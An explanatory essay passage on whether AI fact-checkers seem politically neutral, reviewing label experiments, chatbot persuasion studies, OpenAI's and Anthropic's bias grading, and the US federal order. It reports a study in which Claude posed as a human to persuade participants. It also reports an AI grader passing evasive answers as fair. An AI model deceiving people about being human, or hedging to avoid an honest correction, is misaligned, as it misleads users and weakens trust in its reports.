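Participants showed this bias towards the experts. The AI and crowd labels reduced it significantly, but the label combining experts with AI did not. Under the combined label, participants who strongly believed that AI is unbiased and incorruptible showed much less partisan bias than other participants.

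The average ratings were 3.89 for AI, 3.86 for experts, 3.84 for the combination and 3.66 for the crowd, and only the difference between AI and the crowd was statistically significant. Since AI and experts had almost the same average, the AI label must have reduced the bias by raising trust in unwelcome fact-checks and lowering trust in welcome ones by a similar amount. The crowd label lowered the average by 0.20 points compared with experts, so it would have made unwelcome fact-checks more credible only if it reduced the bias by more than 0.40 points.

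The failure of the combined label is weaker evidence than the success of the AI label. About 160 people saw each label, half of them with a fact-check that cleared their own party. Given the spread of ratings, a label had to reduce the bias by around 0.36 points for the result to be significant. The combined label could have produced a smaller reduction that the researchers were unlikely to detect.

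Moon and his colleagues found similar results in two related experiments. Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023), in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, found that labelling fact-checks about COVID-19 as the work of AI or a consensus of users reduced partisan bias in how people judged them. Moon and Kahlor (2025), in *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, compared AI with human scientists. Participants read a false Twitter post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 in which a politician accused the opposing party of, for example, hiding the dangers of nuclear waste. They then read a fact-check with evidence against the post.

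Moon and Kahlor used a *moderated mediation* model, which estimates a chain of effects and tests whether some condition strengthens or weakens it. In their model, party loyalty affects how credible the fact-checker seems, which affects whether people accept the fact-check. The AI label weakened the influence of party loyalty. According to *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online* (University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, 2024), participants also trusted stories that benefited their own party less once an AI fact-check had refuted them. This result is closer to an effect on belief than anything in the 2023 experiment, which measured only what people thought of the fact-check.

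These results all date from when "AI" had less political meaning. The experiment by Chung and her colleagues appeared online in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and the AI in it had no name or owner. Moon and Kahlor had finished theirs by December 2024, before Trump returned to office and issued his order against "woke AI". Republicans who saw the "AI" label in these experiments may have imagined something like a spam filter. The label might now remind them of ChatGPT and what they have heard about its politics.

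### Progressives in one experiment, Republicans in another

Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher found that the AI label worked mainly on progressives. Leeds School of Business' *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes their two online experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. Participants saw true and false news posts about topics such as vaccines, immigration and taxes, with an AI fact-check, a human fact-check or none. They rated how believable each post was and whether they would comment on it or share it.

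AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the news source's reputation. Thatcher suggests that conservatives find humans predictable and familiar, while progressives may trust the technology.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 experiment, because the researchers measured different gaps. Chung and her colleagues compared reactions to welcome fact-checks, which clear the reader's own side, with reactions to unwelcome ones. Shan and his colleagues compared progressives with conservatives. An AI label could narrow one gap and widen the other. In this table of invented numbers, each figure is the fall in belief after a fact-check.

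| Label | Progressives, welcome | Progressives, unwelcome | Conservatives, welcome | Conservatives, unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| AI | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

With the AI label, the difference in effect between welcome and unwelcome fact-checks drops from 6 points to 2 for both progressives and conservatives. But the average effect rises from 7 points to 10 for progressives and stays at 6 for conservatives, so the gap between the two groups grows from 1 point to 4.

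The samples were also small for this comparison. If each participant saw only one type of fact-check and the two political sides were equal in number, each experiment had about 30 conservatives per type. The experiments could then have missed a difference of up to half a standard deviation in how conservatives rated AI and human fact-checks, although several ratings per person would have made the test more sensitive.

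Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about conservatives. Hegemann, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed in which fictional users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Some posts carried a label from an AI, an independent fact-checker or Community Notes. She recorded whether participants reacted to, reposted or commented on each post.

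Participants engaged with 57.5% of unlabelled posts, and labels overall reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points. AI labels worked best and reliably outperformed labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. However, a 2020 study that Hegemann cites found that AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information.

Trump's false statements are a good test for an AI fact-checker because most Republicans don't welcome corrections of them. But the 1.8-point reduction in engagement, from 57.5, is only about 3%, and engagement doesn't measure belief. A comment might mock the post, and someone who decides not to repost a claim may still believe it. Hegemann's experiment also included no Democrats for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI label narrowed the gap between the parties. Democrats might have responded to the label even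 more strongly.

| Study | Participants | Period | Outcome | Effect of AI label compared with human fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | 645 Democrats and Republicans | Published 2023 | Credibility of the fact-check | Less partisan bias |
| Shan and colleagues | 370 progressives and conservatives, US and UK | News from 2020 and 2022 | Belief in posts and willingness to share them | Stronger among progressives, about equal among conservatives |
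| Hegemann | 1,209 Republicans in the analysis | Published 2025 | Reactions, reposts and comments | Larger fall in engagement |

Republicans may have come to trust AI more between 2022 and 2025, which could explain the difference. This would fit their improved opinion of OpenAI, but the experiments' outcomes differ too much to establish it.

Hegemann raises the possibility that Republicans see AI as less biased than human fact-checkers. Chae and Tewksbury (2024) found some evidence for this in three experiments with 3,978 people, reported in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew that AI had played a part in it. However, fact-checks helped people tell true claims from false ones whether or not they knew about the AI, even among people who had no favourable view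 of AI beforehand.

A more direct test did not support the machine heuristic. *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 526 people saw a political influencer attack a news outlet, followed by a fact-check. The fact-check was no more effective when credited to AI than when credited to a human, even among people who strongly believed in the machine heuristic. If the heuristic affected how people responded to the fact-check, these people should have responded best to the AI label.

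### ChatGPT's name on the verdict

The label in these experiments was usually just "AI", but Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, named ChatGPT. They divided 1,000 people into four groups and had everybody rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Another saw political bias ratings of the media from GroundNews, a service that classifies news coverage. A third saw the GroundNews ratings reversed, and the fourth saw no assessments or ratings.

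The GroundNews ratings raised readers' trust in headlines from their own political side, but readers discounted the ratings on headlines from the other side. With ChatGPT's assessments, average ratings were similar across the political spectrum, and the researchers infer that people saw ChatGPT as more neutral.

But liberals and conservatives could give similar average ratings even if one group trusted ChatGPT more. Suppose a verdict of "accurate" from ChatGPT raises liberals' ratings by 2 points and conservatives' by 1, and a verdict of "inaccurate" lowers them by the same amounts. If the two verdicts are equally common, the changes cancel out in both groups, so the averages match even though conservatives gave ChatGPT's verdicts half as much weight.

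In the researchers' analysis of the individual verdicts, which avoids this problem, politics did matter. Liberals responded most strongly when ChatGPT called a headline inaccurate, and conservatives responded less, a pattern similar to the one Shan and his colleagues found. The difference was small compared with the effect of the verdict itself, which explained about 60 times as much of the variation in ratings.

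The comparison with GroundNews is also weak evidence about the effect of the AI label. ChatGPT judged whether a headline was accurate, while GroundNews described the politics of news coverage, and readers may reasonably treat these as different kinds of information. To isolate the label's effect, the researchers would have needed a group that saw ChatGPT's assessments attributed to a human fact-checker.

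### The same chatbot presented as a human

Other researchers have made this comparison with whole conversations. Their interest grew after Costello, Pennycook and Rand's 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories. Participants in that experiment knew they were talking to an AI, so its reputation for neutrality could have helped it persuade them.

Boissin and colleagues, including all three of those researchers, tested this by describing the same chatbot in different ways. They recruited people who held a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. The 955 participants who remained after exclusions each had two rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. Half read that their partner was an AI, and half that it was an "expert". The researchers also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a more human tone.

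Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's facts and evidence persuaded people, and that a human who could assemble the same facts as calmly would be equally persuasive.

Some participants didn't believe the label. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner in words that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. The "expert" group also had a higher dropout rate (47.5%, against 42.7%), but counting all dropouts as unpersuaded didn't change the result either.

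The researchers report very strong statistical support for a model without label or tone, with odds of about 500,000 to 1 over the fuller model. But the fuller model contained six extra terms for the label, the tone and their combinations, and the calculation penalises all six together, so the odds against an effect of the label alone would be much lower.

In *Artificial Influence?* (2025), Natasha Goel and colleagues had 1,690 Americans with at least one false or unsupported belief talk to GPT-4o for up to five rounds. Each participant thought they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic or another survey respondent who disagreed with them. People became less certain of their beliefs in every group, and 29% switched to the accurate statement. The "expert" reduced certainty significantly more than the "respondent" did, but "ChatGPT" did not.

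This result counts against the idea that people listen to an AI because it has no side. Attributing the arguments to ChatGPT gave them no clear advantage over attributing them to a fellow respondent who openly disagreed with the participants and had no claim to neutrality or knowledge. This doesn't show that the expert label worked better than the ChatGPT label, since a significant difference and a non-significant one can come from effects of similar size.

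*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) also reports that the conversations reduced certainty in all the false beliefs associated with Democrats and in most of those associated with Republicans, but not in those about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. These results describe the conversations in general, so they don't show whether the AI label helped or hurt.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effect of an AI label differed by party. The 1,601 participants each read a message in favour of a policy, such as paying college athletes. The message was labelled as the work of an expert AI or a human expert, or had no label. Support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the labels or in how Democrats and Republicans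 responded to them. But the researchers deliberately chose policies that don't divide the parties, so there may have been no partisan gap for an AI label to narrow.

In a more recent experiment, labelling the chatbot as an AI made it clearly less persuasive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited Americans and Britons who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and each believed a conspiracy theory. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them, either openly as an AI or posing as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when Claude was presented as an AI and about 13 when it was presented as a human. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts.

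The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but no comparable group from the AI condition. If the 87 had stayed and hadn't changed their minds, the human label's advantage would have shrunk from 5.9 points to about 1.7. If they had responded like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the advantage would have been about 4 points.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may have become warier of chatbots since Boissin's experiment, or may be especially wary of them on health. Either would limit AI's usefulness as a fact-checker, since the label would then work only while AI had a good reputation, or only on low-stakes subjects.

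### Perceived neutrality as a cause or a consequence

Ballot and colleagues also tried to explain why the human label did better. They used a *mediation analysis*, which multiplies the label's effect on a perception by the link between that perception and belief change. The human label raised perceived neutrality by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of perceived neutrality was associated with a further 5.65-point fall in confidence. The product is about 3.8 points, roughly two-thirds of the human label's advantage.

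The researchers randomly assigned only the label and measured perceived neutrality after the conversation, so their results don't establish that people changed their minds because their partner seemed neutral. Suppose a chatbot's evidence convinces 50 people out of 100. If those 50 afterwards rate it 5 for neutrality and the others rate it 3, perceived neutrality will predict belief change perfectly even though it didn't cause any. People do seem to judge sources in this way, since participants in Young and de-Wit's experiment thought a newspaper was more biased when it contradicted what they had reason to believe.

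The mediation analysis would look the same if the human label had worked for another reason. For example, people may listen more politely to a trainee social worker and then describe whoever persuaded them as fair. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their measure of the machine heuristic. Participants who believed more strongly in the heuristic changed their minds more, but others may have lowered their opinion of AI because it had just argued against them.

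In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than those who thought they had debated a human. But participants guessed their opponent's identity at the end of the debate, and the researchers warn that being persuaded might have influenced the guess.

Goel and colleagues found no evidence that people who thought AI was more objective and knowledgeable were more persuaded by "ChatGPT". This counts against perceived neutrality as the main reason chatbots persuade, but it doesn't rule out an effect. People who think AI is objective may already use it often and have heard its arguments before. They would then learn less from one more conversation, which could hide a real benefit of perceived neutrality.

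A convincing test has to change how neutral the same chatbot seems to randomly chosen people. The warnings about ChatGPT did this by making it look biased, and showing or hiding Grok's brand name did something similar. Changing the label from "human" to "AI" is a much less precise test, because it also affects how expert, warm or threatening the partner seems. Boissin cautioned in an interview with Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that her result doesn't mean the source never matters, and said her group planned to test an AI presented as an adversary or a low-trust source.

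## Attempts to make an assistant look neutral

Platforms can label a fact-check "AI" without changing its text. Developers can also change what the assistant writes by instructing it to be neutral, grading its answers for bias or having it cite sources that the reader trusts. AI companies and the US government have focused on instructions and grading, but of the attempts described here, only an experiment on cited sources measured whether corrections worked better.

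### Instructing a model to be neutral

Besides collecting ratings of slant, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to take a neutral stance on political questions and had readers judge the new answers. These answers were more ambivalent, and Harrison reports that they more often contained words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". When asked about the death penalty, a Google model acknowledged uncertainty, gave strong arguments for both positions and concluded that the states remain divided.

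Readers saw significantly less left-wing slant in the neutral answers, particularly Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab. Readers also rated these answers higher in quality and were more likely to trust them. Republicans became more interested in using the models in future, but the researchers call this increase modest. The fall in perceived slant may not have been large either, since even a small change can be statistically significant in a survey of thousands of people.

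The test didn't measure corrections. Most of the questions were about values, so readers had no false belief for the model to correct. An answer that treats both sides fairly is also easy to trust, because readers can accept it without giving up a belief.

The prompt could still help corrections indirectly. A Republican who finds a chatbot fair on guns and the death penalty may keep using it, and may then be more willing to listen when it says a claim about taxes is false. In the earlier Bayesian example, a correction would lower belief in the claim to 45% if the suspected chance of bias were 0.25, and to 33% if it were 0.10. But nobody in this test went on to receive a correction, and the researchers think the ambivalent wording itself reduced the perceived slant. If the model used the same wording about taxes, it might not correct the false claim at all.

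A neutrality prompt may also leave other biases in place. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that telling ChatGPT and Gemini models to be neutral barely reduced their tendency to favour themselves.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic grade their models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) presents a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five questions range in wording from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. An answer counted as biased if it dismissed the user's views, amplified the user's political language, presented opinions as the model's own, covered only one side or refused to engage without a good reason.

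The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. These scores don't show which way a model leans, so o3's 0.138 could reflect bias towards either party, or even refusals. Readers' rating of −0.17 for o3, by contrast, placed it on the left.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased without contradicting the estimate, which would still be a low rate but a hundred times the published one. The test leaves out web search, so its results can't confirm or refute the complaint that chatbots rely on left-wing media.

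Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* in November 2025. It describes a test that used 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers of six models, including itself. It checked whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model had refused either request. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, but it didn't survey them for this test.

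Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's own two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Grok's score is surprising because readers in the summer of 2025 had rated its answers the furthest left of any major model's. Both results could be right, since a model may write equally good essays for each side on request and still choose the liberal side when someone asks whether the minimum wage should rise.

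Anthropic reports that Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of their even-handedness grades, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The AI graders were more consistent, but a company interested in perceived slant needs to know where people disagree. A single grade would not show if Republicans saw bias in an answer that Democrats considered fair.

AI graders can also rate evasive answers as fair. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader might likewise accept an answer that politely avoids correcting a false claim.

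OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. These sessions could reveal complaints that the test misses, but they don't affect its scores.

### The federal order and its purchasing rules

Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

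The order names only one ideological dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion, in which it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) points out that this defines political bias by the government's own position on disputed issues. A model that met the standard might therefore look neutral to many Republicans and partisan to many Democrats.

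In December 2025, the White House budget director issued guidance on the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It repeats the two principles without mentioning DEI. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, or for features that make a model cite its sources. A vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose its contract. By May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) was putting these requirements into its contracts.

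Under this guidance, users' perceptions count only if somebody complains. A complaint shows that one person saw bias, but not how many others would, and an organised group can easily send hundreds. The memo's title mentions public trust, but the memo doesn't call for agencies or vendors to measure it.

| Standard | What it examines | Who judges | Role of users' perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five kinds of bias in answers to about 500 questions | GPT-5 | None in the score |
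| Anthropic | Equal treatment of opposing requests, opposing views, refusals | Claude, with GPT-5 as a check | None in the score |
| Federal Register (the order) | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | Federal agencies | None |
| Vought (the guidance) | Vendors' documents and, optionally, their bias tests | Federal agencies | Complaints |

The order also allows vendors to comply by disclosing any ideological judgments built into the model, for example by publishing its instructions. Disclosure is honest, but it could make corrections less effective. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a general notice about imperfect neutrality did little or no harm, but telling people that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party reduced its effect by about a quarter. A vendor that disclosed a definite lean would give people on the other side much the same warning.

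These rules apply only to models that the government buys. They could still affect the chatbots everyone else uses if a company finds it easier to change one model than to maintain two.

### Citing sources from the reader's side

An assistant that can't lose its partisan reputation might rely on the reputation of the sources it cites. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested this in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking* with 682 people in the United States. Participants read misinformation that favoured either their own side or the other side, then saw an AI's verdict that cited a source on their side, a source on the other side or a third party.

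Citing a source from the reader's own side made the correction more effective only when the misinformation also favoured that side, as when a Republican who believes a flattering claim about tax cuts learns that a conservative source has rejected it. Readers also resist corrections most in these cases.

The result resembles Senator Isakson's success against the death panels rumour, when he also spoke against his own side. The source helps because readers know which side it is on, and the assistant doesn't have to look more neutral.

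It is less certain that there were no gains elsewhere. If the six combinations were equal in size, each contained about 114 people, and the difference between any two would have a margin of error of about 0.26 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore have missed smaller benefits.

He and colleagues' experiment with headlines also suggests caution. The chatbot that cited outlets on the reader's side was no better than the other chatbot at discrediting false headlines, even flattering ones.

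This method would be harder to use in practice than to test. The assistant would have to know or guess the user's politics and then find a suitable source. Such sources can be scarce; few Republicans, for example, corrected the death panels rumour on television. Users who compared answers might also feel manipulated if they found that the assistant had picked different sources for Democrats and Republicans.

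An assistant could avoid guessing each reader's politics by citing sources from both sides to everyone, whenever both have rejected the claim. Readers would still see a source they trust, although the other source might put some of them off.

### One correction in three versions

On a question of values, an assistant can present both sides without leaving out anything the user needs. If the user holds a false belief about a settled fact, presenting both sides withholds the correction. Suppose the voter from the earlier example asks whether tax cuts pay for themselves. A blunt answer might be:

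> No, that's false. Tax cuts cost more revenue than they bring in, and the politicians who tell you otherwise are misleading you.

A hedged answer might be:

> This is a complex issue with strong views on both sides. Supporters argue that lower taxes encourage growth, which increases revenue. Critics argue that tax cuts increase the deficit. It's worth considering both perspectives carefully.

An answer that is firm on the fact but open on values might be:

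> A tax cut can help the economy grow, and the growth brings back some of the lost revenue, but rarely all of it. Whether a tax cut is worth its cost is a separate question. Some people support tax cuts because they want workers and businesses to keep more of their money. Others would rather use the money for public services or to reduce the deficit.

Everything in the hedged answer is true, but nothing in it contradicts the claim. If the assistant would give this answer whether or not the claim were true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a voter who was 70% sure of the claim stays 70% sure, even if they trust the assistant completely. In the same model, a plain "false" lowers the voter's confidence in the claim slightly, to 68%, even if they are 90% sure that the assistant is biased.

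Hedging may make readers more doubtful without helping them tell what is true. In He and colleagues' experiment, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, but in one of the two studies it also lowered trust in true ones.

The blunt answer includes an unnecessary accusation against politicians. Leaving it out makes the answer less hostile without making it less accurate. The firm-and-open answer also makes clear that a voter can accept the fact about revenue and still support tax cuts.

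Leaving policy implications out of a correction could matter a great deal if people resist corrections to protect their standing in a group. Republicans might more readily accept that a tax cut loses revenue if the answer doesn't imply that they should oppose the cut. Similarly, Kahan's pro-market participants took climate evidence more seriously after reading about geoengineering.

The firm-and-open answer could also fail. Some voters will see the word "not" and take the rest as an attempt to placate them. Others may remember the two respectable positions on tax cuts but forget that one claim about the cuts was wrong. An experiment could test this by giving the three answers to randomly chosen people, then measuring how much they believe the claim and how biased they think the assistant is.

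Persuading people goes further than stating a fact. Anthropic has trained Claude to present objective data without suggesting that users need to change their minds. DiGiuseppe and Robison instead instructed ChatGPT to argue participants out of their beliefs. An assistant that only states the facts may provoke less resistance, but it may also change fewer minds.

### Who decides that a fact is settled

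None of the written standards from the companies or the government requires a hedged answer. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to give multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The federal order requires truthful answers to factual questions.

A grader might still reward hedging. Anthropic's check for opposing views looks for statements with words such as "however" and "although", which the hedged answer could easily include. The check is meant for contentious topics, so the outcome depends largely on whether someone has classified the tax question as contentious.

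In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall gives an example of a model treating a settled question as open. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that individuals should decide for themselves. Google quickly fixed the answer. Hall uses the case to argue that models should present competing views when values conflict or the evidence is mixed, but state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He concedes that it is enormously difficult to decide which questions are settled, and asks companies to be transparent about how they decide.

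The government's rules let agencies make part of that decision. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, objects that companies can lose federal contracts if their models don't match an agency's own definition of "truth-seeking". It expects the order to promote censorship and make AI less reliable. If an administration claimed that its tax cuts would pay for themselves, a vendor might prefer the hedged answer to avoid an argument with its customer.

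### The case for pursuing perceived neutrality, and the incentive to complain

People who think a chatbot is biased against them learn less from it and may stop using it, which is a practical reason to make it look neutral. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* warns that slanted AI could divide people into those who trust it and those who don't, and that offering assistants with different politics might make polarisation worse. The institute, a conservative think tank, wants AI to be accurate about facts and neutral between lawful opinions on values, an approach similar to the firm-and-open answer.

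Hall argues that companies should let the public judge whether answers are slanted instead of relying on their own models' grades. A company could then discover that answers it considers balanced look partisan to half the country. But he told Harrison that large surveys are too expensive to repeat regularly. He suggests surveying small groups and training AI graders on their responses, although AI can't yet predict people's perceptions accurately.

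*Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that complete neutrality is impossible, since even a moderate position is a political one. It recommends approximating neutrality instead. The approximations listed in Fisher (2025), the paper behind it, include refusing to answer, avoiding political positions, presenting a range of reasonable views and being open about any slant. Most of these make sense when a user asks how to vote, but on a settled question of fact, a refusal helps the voter no more than the hedged answer does.

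From 1949 to 1987, a US federal rule called the Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting viewpoints. Many people believe that it led broadcasters to avoid such issues altogether, according to *AI's Political Architecture*. An AI company under pressure to look balanced could likewise decide that correcting political claims isn't worth the trouble.

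A more serious objection is that aiming for perceived neutrality rewards whoever complains of bias. Suppose equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats rate an assistant's slant, with negative ratings meaning left-leaning, and the company adjusts the assistant until the average is zero. At first both parties rate it zero. Republican politicians then campaign against it, and Republicans' rating falls to −0.20 although its answers haven't changed. The overall average is now −0.10, so the company moves the answers to the right until each party's rating has risen by 0.10. Republicans now rate it −0.10 and Democrats +0.10. Republicans have gained more favourable answers by campaigning, which gives Democrats a reason to do the same.

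*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* argues that exaggerated findings of bias could help Trump coerce companies into skewing their assistants' answers in his favour.

Blind ratings offer partial protection against campaigns to discredit an assistant. If readers don't know which company's model they are judging, a campaign against ChatGPT can't lower its ratings just by damaging its reputation. But it might still change what people consider a neutral answer about tariffs.

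Companies can also use ratings only for questions of value, and test factual answers separately for accuracy. Complaints would then shift to which questions count as factual. For example, a politician could insist that economists have not settled whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Publishing the criteria for classifying questions in advance would make it harder for a company to reclassify one under pressure.

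If a company ignores an unfair accusation of bias, people who believe it will discount the assistant's corrections. But changing the assistant's answers may not win those people back. The warning that ChatGPT leaned right worked on Democrats even though readers in a blind test had judged OpenAI's models to lean left, so moving ChatGPT's answers further left would hardly have helped.
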